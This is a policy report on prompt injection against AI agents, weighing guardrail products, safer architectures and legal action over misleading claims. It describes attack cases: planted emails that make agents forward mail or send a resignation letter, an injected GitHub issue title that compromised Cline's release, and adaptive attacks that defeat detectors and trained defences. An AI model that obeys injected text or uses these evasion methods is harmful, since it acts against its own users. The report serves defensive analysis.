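# Policy options for insecure language models: buying guardrails, funding safer architectures and prosecuting misleading security claims

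## Why language models follow instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a language model follow instructions hidden in the data it is given. The attacker puts the instructions somewhere a model will read them, such as an email, a web page or a job application. The weakness was named in 2022 and still has no fix. It did limited harm when models only produced text for people to read. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, browsers and software repositories, where a model that follows an injected instruction can leak a file or send a payment. The problem now concerns purchasing departments, research funders and regulators as well as engineers.

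### One sequence of tokens

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) is to follow the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The text the model starts from is called the prompt, and it usually contains far more than the user typed. A typical application joins the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has fetched into one sequence.

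An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send mail, change files or move money. To use a tool, the model produces a line of text, in an agreed format, that names the tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software detects that line, runs the tool and appends the result, including any text the agent has looked up, to the same sequence that contains the agent's instructions. The model then continues from there.

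Developers use special markers, called role tags, to show where their instructions, the user's words and a tool's output begin and end, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. However, the tags are themselves tokens, so they influence the model's predictions but don't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in tool output.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly role tags can influence a model. They trained a simple classifier to read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model associates with each token. The training text was identical under every tag, so the classifier could learn only from the tags. They then tested it on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure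 was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words, so the result depended on how the passages sounded rather than how they were labelled. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

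When a user asks an assistant to summarise the unread mail, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, a list of tools (read mail, send mail) and the user's request. The model produces a call to the mail-reading tool, and the software appends a dozen messages to the sequence. In one of them, a stranger writes that the assistant must forward the inbox to an outside address before summarising anything. The model now predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A summary is a likely continuation because the user asked for one, but so is a call to the send-mail tool if the stranger's order is well phrased. Which one the model produces depends on the wording and on its training. If it produces the call, the software sends the mail. The attacker needs no stolen password or bug in the code, because the call is in the right format and the user gave the assistant permission to send mail.

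OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes almost this case, with tax documents as the target. It also describes a demonstration on Atlas, a browser in which an agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's automated tester planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

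### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Both email cases are indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants an instruction in material the model reads while working. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues and Liu and colleagues with introducing the idea. It notes that the attacker doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent and only has to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page or a database record.

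In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, instead of entering text to translate, someone using a translation service might tell it to print its confidential instructions. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* mentions a real case in which attackers extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model do what its developer forbids, such as explaining how to synthesise a drug. It need not involve passing off data as an instruction. The user is entitled to give instructions, and the only issue is whether the model should carry out this one. The terms are used loosely, however. In an April 2026 study of injections on the public web, Google equated direct injection with jailbreaking, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when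 it imitates a more privileged source. The important difference for a buyer is who gets hurt, because an indirect injection makes the agent act against its own user, who may see nothing wrong, whereas a jailbreak defeats the developer's rules at the user's request. A seller's test results for one are little evidence of how the product handles the other.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

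Security engineers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written login page builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor types into a command, roughly "find the user whose name is '...'". If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as part of the command.

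Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer first gives the database a command with a placeholder for the name, which fixes the command's structure. The visitor's text then fills the placeholder, and the database can treat it only as a value to look up. If the visitor types SQL code into the box, the database searches for a user with that name.

Developers often use placeholders in prompts too, but filling one just produces a longer sequence of tokens. The model has no earlier stage at which it parses the command and fixes its structure, and natural language has no syntax that separates commands from data. "Send me the figures by Friday" is an order when the user types it, but a fact to report when it appears in an email the model has been asked to summarise. The model also can't treat the email as an opaque value, the way a database treats a name, because summarising a message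 requires working out what its sender is asking for.

### The inherently confusable deputy

On 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and withholds most surnames. He worries that professionals who see prompt injection as similar to SQL injection will expect an equally good fix, and he thinks there may never be one. Inside the model there is only ever a "next token", with no distinction between instructions and data. Detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data and marking the data more clearly all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

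David C proposed a different category, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. In ordinary software an engineer can fix this, for example by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model cannot reliably make that check, so he called it an "inherently confusable deputy".

The people who own the risk should therefore accept that some of it will remain, whatever product they buy. Designers should assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and should limit the damage with deterministic checks, which are rules that ordinary program code enforces regardless of what an attacker gets the model to output. David C liked a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges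 should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose its send-mail tool when it opened a stranger's message. The Record reported that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

David C wrote of "a good chance" that no proper fix will arrive, but his argument concerns current models. The lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data does not prove that models must keep failing. People also lack one, yet a competent secretary does not obey every letter that arrives. According to Ye and colleagues, a model might resist by recognising that a passage came from a web page and so carries no authority, or by matching the passage to attacks in its training data. Only the first method would work against attacks nobody has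 seen before, and they interpret the evidence as showing that current defences rely mostly on the second. Better training could change that, but it would only make failure unlikely, without providing the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

Companies that sell agents also doubt that prompt injection can be fully solved. Two weeks after the NCSC's warning, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that deterministic guarantees are hard to give. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise says that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software vulnerabilities, was still calling it an "unresolved problem".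 The two companies' statements are more believable because sellers rarely volunteer flaws in their products. But the companies also have a motive to publish such caveats, which limit what customers can later claim they were promised.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented intrusion so far was at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort issue reports filed on GitHub, which hosts its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, could run commands on its host machine. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could take over the agent by putting an instruction in a report's title. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that the release process also used, and so get the credentials for publishing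 new versions.

Khan alerted Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he went public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the one it should have deleted to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no theft of user data.

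*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in the title of one particular report. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, however, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly". The thief probably got in through prompt injection, and a slow response and a botched revocation left the system exposed. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which matches David C's worst-case assumption.

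Ordinary businesses have taken up the technique too. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, including a security vendor, behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts' success varied between assistants and over time. They arrive in the user's turn of the conversation, so a model that respected every role tag would still be exposed to them.

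*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then validated the matches partly by manual inspection. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written four-fifths of them. Many were defensive, meant to protect content or expose bots, while others were meant to improve a reputation. Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks and attempts at search promotion, with a few crude efforts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category, however, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

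Later reports describe more purposeful activity. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Back in March, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) had warned US state and local governments that attackers were testing the method. Researchers' attacks still go well beyond those found in the web scans. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

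### Measuring how often attacks work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found work. They had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small models given plain text followed the injected instruction in 8% of runs. Commercial closed models did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

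These figures are attack success rates, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports benchmarks with higher rates, over 60% for leading models with several tools and 50% to 80% for commercial coding agents. The tasks differ, since a summariser has no tools to misuse, and so do the attacks. Most injections on the web are fixed strings not tailored to any particular model, and Khodayari and colleagues expect better-targeted ones to follow.

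A static test has the same limitation. It runs a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed, so it measures how well a product resists known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. OpenAI's automated tester, for example, proposes an injection, simulates how the agent would react, rewrites the injection and tries again. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

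Attackers can also raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly, and an email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Governments and companies have three main policy options, each of which addresses a different part of this problem. The first is to buy guardrails, products that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block anything they flag as hostile. Guardrails are meant to make a successful injection less likely, but the model remains as confusable as before, and attackers can reword text that a filter has learned to catch. The second is to fund separation architectures, system designs that prevent untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. The model will still sometimes be fooled, but these designs limit the consequences. The third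 is to take legal action against vendors who overstate their security, which affects what buyers know but doesn't stop attacks directly. David C told buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection, and the risk of prosecution gives vendors a reason to make more modest claims.

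## What guardrail products do and how many attacks they stop

Buyers rarely get a guardrail on its own. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic runs classifiers and hires people to attack its products, while Microsoft combines standing instructions written to resist attacks, markers around untrusted text and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Most of these combinations draw on four kinds of mitigation: separate detector models, extra wording in the prompt, training that makes the model harder to fool, and output filters in ordinary code. All four can score well in static tests, but only output filters have held up against adaptive attacks, and only on a narrow task.

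### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the broadest adaptive test so far, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks (*The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Every attack was adaptive, with each batch of candidate texts built on the best of the last. The four families of attack differ in how they produce candidates:

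- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of token would help.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks, with success as its reward.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and have a language model rewrite the most promising.
- Human attacks came from an online contest with over 500 participants.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Designers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

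These rates are for an attacker with plenty of computing power who can keep trying and learn from each failure. They show that someone can break a defence, but they don't measure how often an attack in a stranger's email would get through. They also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper.

### Detector models

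A detector is a second model, usually a small one, that reads a passage before or after the main model does. The passage might be an email that an agent has just fetched. The detector scores how much the passage looks like an attack. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold, and if the score is higher, the product blocks the passage or returns a stock refusal. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. Detectors are popular because a company can add one without changing its main model.

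Nasr and colleagues tested four guardrail products: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Google keeps Model Armor's design private. The other three are versions of BERT, a small language model, trained further on harmless prompts and known attacks. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Contestants found 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting.

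Many of the successful attacks read like routine office procedure. A request to delete a file may be hostile or normal, depending on what the user asked for and how the company works, and a detector that checks the passage without that context cannot distinguish the two. If its operator made it flag every such request, it would block a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

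The software company Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that a detector also has to be quick, which usually means using a less capable model than the one it protects. An attacker can then disguise an instruction as a puzzle or a role-play that the main model can decode but the detector can't. A detector as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive, and it may not solve the problem. In a test described below, a filter that used the same model as its target was the first defence to fail.

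Two research designs try not to rely on known attacks. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect passage. If the model fails, the passage has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags an injection. Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked, and 95% with that knowledge. They also got past DataSentinel in every case, and the protected model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

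### Extra wording in the prompt

The cheapest mitigation is to add text to the prompt. "Spotlighting" uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to treat them differently. "Prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Neither method separately checks whether a passage is hostile.

Spotlighting and sandwiching are defences that add wording to the prompt. In a static test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks, as few as 1% of attacks succeeded against them. The adaptive search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Sandwiching reminds the model what the user wants, but an attacker can present the malicious step as something the user's task requires. Nasr and colleagues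 saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the extra wording and without it.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in data. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, puts instructions and data in separate sections of the prompt and removes any section markers that an attacker has put in the data. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, uses pairs of answers to the same injected prompt, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker, and trains the model to make the first more likely.

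In a static test on AgentDojo, attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search attack raised that to 96%. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried. Chawin Sitawarin, one of their lead authors, had also helped to create StruQ. Most of the attacks on these trained models imitated the developer's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a passage's role from how it sounds.

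Nasr and colleagues blame the training data, because a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist only similar ones. Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers had the same problem. They got meaningful robustness only when they kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model during training, and even then the model resisted only the kinds of attack they had included.

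Red Hat reports that training models to rank instructions by source has improved resistance to attacks by 10% to 63%, depending on the benchmark, but that models still resist only about 95% of attacks at best. It sees promise in a newer method, ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each data token. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so the model no longer has to infer from the wording which text is data. The model needs extra training to use the rotation, and Red Hat says the technique is not yet perfect.

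### Output filters in ordinary code

An output filter screens the model's finished response before anyone sees it. The simplest kind is a deterministic check that blocks any response containing a forbidden string.

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, into the standing instructions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model tried to extract them. It sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, each time rewriting the prompts that had come closest. They tested nine configurations, ranging from no defence to every defence combined.

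Most defences looked effective at first. Sandwiching had leaked only fragments of the instructions after 25 rounds. But when tested alone, each defence without an output filter eventually leaked most or all of what it was meant to protect. Input screening, which combined a list of suspicious patterns with a detector built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed in round 39. Security rules in the prompt lasted until round 49, markers around the user's text until round 84, ranked instructions until round 247 and sandwiching until round 277. The output filter leaked nothing, either alone or combined with the other defences, and repeat runs, counted in the paper as 15,000 attacks, produced no leaks either.

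That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter would have blocked almost anything that counted as a leak. It blocked responses that contained text from the standing instructions, and the scoring program checked for a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of those instructions. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that neither program would detect a secret that the model had encoded, paraphrased or spelled out one character at a time. They tested only single user messages, with no indirect injection and no tools for the model to misuse.

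The experiment also supports layering more than its headline suggests. When the researchers removed the output filter but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst scored 0.1 on a scale where each exposed secret adds 0.3, so none exposed a secret word for word. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product by name.

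An output filter works well for protecting a password, because the operator can list the exact string. It is much less useful for an assistant that handles email, because almost everything in the inbox is confidential and the assistant's job includes sending some of it to other people. No list of forbidden strings would separate a leak from a legitimate reply. Code can check other things, such as who the recipient is, but those checks are part of the design of the whole system.

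### What protection costs in usefulness

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness as well as security, because a detector could stop every attack by blocking everything. It tested eight defences on 13 datasets of tasks such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code, mostly with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The injected instructions told the model to promote a product, pass on a phishing link or falsely report a system failure.

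The researchers used two static attacks and one adaptive attack. In the adaptive attack, another small model made the injection subtler if the defence had caught it and more forceful if the target model had ignored it. The table gives average results for six of the defences. Usefulness is the average task score without an attack, and the static column shows results for an attack that combines several known tricks.

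| Defence | Usefulness with no attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer (removes suspect text) | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ (training) | 58% | 7% | 21% |

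No defence in the table kept the success rate of adaptive attacks low without making the model less useful. Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks but made the model useless on most of the datasets. PISanitizer, which Geng's own group had developed earlier, did not reduce usefulness and did very well against static attacks, but it did worse against adaptive ones. SecAlign++ offered the best balance of security and usefulness on these tasks but did worse with agents. On AgentDojo it cut the success rate of a static attack from 42% to zero, but the agent's success rate on its own tasks fell from 52% to 19%.

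The 21% attack success rate for SecAlign++ is not directly comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against Meta SecAlign. The tests differed in tasks, models and effort, with Geng and colleagues using a small attacking model and a limited number of rewrites. An adaptive attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence, so it means little without a description of how hard the testers tried.

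Some attacks use false statements and contain no instruction to detect, so a filter would have to distinguish true statements from false ones to catch them. Geng and colleagues planted false statements in documents that a model used to answer questions. With no defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. PIGuard left that figure unchanged, and SecAlign++ reduced it only to 58%.

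### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is hostile. In a million inputs, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112.

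Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 100 would still be right only once in 101 alarms. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the detector flagged only 0.01% of harmless inputs, nearly half of its alarms would be real. The rarity of attacks matters just as much. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, one web page in 124,000, the original detector would be right about once in 1,400 alarms. A company that attackers single out would see a higher share of real alarms.

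If staff review the alarms, they will spend most of their time on harmless messages and may start dismissing alarms without reading them. If the product blocks messages automatically, the company loses 1% of its legitimate traffic. Either way, a buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate on its own kind of text. In Geng and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard did not change usefulness on several datasets but cut it from 97% to 51% on a dataset of web search questions.

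### What mathematics rules out

Better engineering can improve these trade-offs, but for some rules no guardrail can be perfect. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long proved exactly when a perfect guardrail can exist.

In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes an output. An exact guard blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else. For a model that could produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether the policy forbids a given string.

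If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a string, the guard can run it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, it can be used to build such an algorithm. The model can produce every string, so for any given string, a search through the model's prompts and random choices will eventually find a prompt that leads to it. Running the guard on that prompt and string then shows whether the policy forbids the string. An undecidable policy has no such algorithm, so it cannot have an exact guard.

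An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would do harm. Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program creates one that does harm only if the original finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will finish. Every guardrail enforcing a ban on harmful programs therefore misjudges infinitely many outputs, and one that lets no forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

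None of this means that guardrails fail often, because the infinitely many mistakes could all involve strings that almost never come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate, although no general method can build such guards. The theorem also doesn't apply when the length of a response is limited, as it is in real products. The number of possible outputs is then finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem doesn't apply either where software can see and stop each action an agent takes, because that software can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly.

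The theorem applies even less directly to prompt injection, because it concerns the classification of outputs. Amer and colleagues warn that an agent's vulnerability to instructions in documents is a separate matter. The result gives buyers a reason to distrust any general promise of perfect protection, but they cannot use it to tell whether a particular product misses 2% of attacks or 60%. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of an output specify a tolerated error rate and the pattern of use and kind of attacker that rate assumes.

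### Repeated attempts and the latest models

Published attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model from late 2025. Strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

The table compares these rates with 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, where p is the 4.7% success rate of a single attempt.

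| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rises far more slowly than the formula predicts, so the attempts were not independent, probably because some targets were much weaker than others. In an extreme case, attempts might succeed 47% of the time against a tenth of the targets and never against the rest. One attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time on average, but even 100 attempts would succeed against only a tenth of the targets. A buyer can't calculate the risk of persistent attack from a single-attempt figure. For Opus 4.5, the formula would have overstated that risk, and the single-attempt figure alone would have understated it by a factor of 13.

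Anthropic's models have improved a lot since then. The company's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 use a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that it covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5 because the benchmark changed.

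Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external indirect-injection benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one indirect attack in 35 got through, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

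Opus 5 did best in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The tests also can't cover types of attack that the testers didn't think of.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a second result of zero, from a test of Auto Mode that Anthropic commissioned. In Auto Mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands after an automatic safety check instead of asking the user. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon designed an attack for that target, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.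 *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, also includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A working attack is good evidence even though PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

### Are guardrails worth buying?

*The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, by Sander Schulhoff, disputes the value of guardrails. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection contest that collected over 600,000 attacks, and was a lead author of Nasr and colleagues' study. He describes a typical sale in which a vendor runs an automated attack tool against a company's model, shows the alarmed security chief the results and offers a guardrail to fix the problem. He says the attack results prove little because such tools work on every model, and the guardrail's high score comes from a static test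 that uses prompts written to fool other systems. He adds that contestants who faced guardrails took a little longer but did not give up, and that a company with a guardrail is likely to become overconfident.

He also thinks that most companies have little to protect. A chatbot with no tools can only produce text that a user could get elsewhere. A system that looks up documents needs proper access permissions, and an agent that runs code needs to run it in isolation. The serious danger comes from agents that read text from strangers and can also act, such as an assistant that reads and sends email. He recommends protecting these agents with ordinary security practice, staff who understand AI, and designs such as CaMeL, which limit what an agent can do after a successful attack.

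Schulhoff sells courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming (paid attempts to break a client's system), so he gains if companies spend less on guardrails and more on expertise. However, he also tells most companies not to bother red-teaming a model on its own, which runs against that interest. His main evidence is the study he helped to write, so his essay does not independently confirm it.

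One of his arguments is weak. He points out that the number of possible prompts has a million digits, so a guardrail that claims to catch 99% of attacks would still miss an astronomical number. But nobody sends prompts at random, and what matters is how hard it is to find one that works. Amer and colleagues make a similar point about their own theorem: an infinite number of errors is compatible with a tiny error rate. (Whether a vendor has the evidence to advertise "99%" is a question for consumer-protection law.)

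The best reply to Schulhoff is that some attacks are easier to stop than those made by contestants. Most injections on the web are fixed strings, which detectors are good at catching. Nasr and colleagues' software also saw the detector's score after every attempt, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never learn why it failed. But attackers can get that feedback by downloading an open detector and practising against it in private.

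Safeguards have also sharply reduced successful attacks in tests of some products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. This result is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that guardrails don't work, but Anthropic was testing its own product, so the result is weak evidence about a detector that a company buys separately and attaches to someone else's model.

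Schulhoff's claim that most deployments are safe without protection is also too broad. A chatbot that looks up documents can pass a phishing link to its user even if it has no tools, as happened with Geng and colleagues' injections. Schulhoff was also writing before the intrusion at Cline, when he could still say that prompt injection had caused no serious damage. Cline's agent did have the combination of abilities he warns about.

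Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that a guardrail may add little when a system's design already restricts what the model can do. VentureBeat reports that when the model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes, even without safeguards.

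## How governments and companies buy AI security

A vendor that has attacked its own guardrail knows roughly how easy it is to break, while the customer usually sees only a demonstration and a score from a static test. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had earlier received excellent scores on such tests. More public bodies now have to choose guardrails. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, in which 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

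### When buyers cannot tell good products from bad

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the products on a market are good and half are bad. A good product costs 70 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a bad one costs 10 and is worth 20. If buyers could tell them apart, good products would sell for between 70 and 100 and bad ones for between 10 and 20, and both sides would gain from every sale.

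If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they will pay no more than 60, the average value of a product. A vendor of good products would lose at least 10 on each sale at that price or below, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only bad products remain, and the price falls to 20 or less. For every 100 products, this eliminates the total gain of 1,500 that sales of the 50 good ones would have created, leaving only the 500 from the bad ones.

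Good vendors stay in the market if more than 62.5% of the products are good. When a share g of the products is good, buyers will pay up to 20 + 80g, which exceeds the good vendors' cost of 70 once g is above 62.5%.

A test can also keep good vendors in the market, even if it makes some mistakes, as long as bad products fail it much more often than good ones. Suppose there are 100 products, half of them good, and 90% of the good ones pass the test, along with 30% of the bad ones. Then 45 good and 15 bad products pass, so three-quarters of the products with a pass are good, and buyers will pay up to 80 for one. If the test is so easy that 99% of good products and 95% of bad ones pass, a pass raises the chance that a product is good only from 50% to 51%. Buyers will then pay about 61, and the good vendors will still leave.

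Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's model to software security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Vendors say their software is secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and refuse to pay extra for security, so vendors can't recover what they spend on it. Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling, which may not hold for guardrails. A vendor that has run only static tests may sincerely believe that a weak guardrail works well, in which case an outside test has to produce information that nobody had before.

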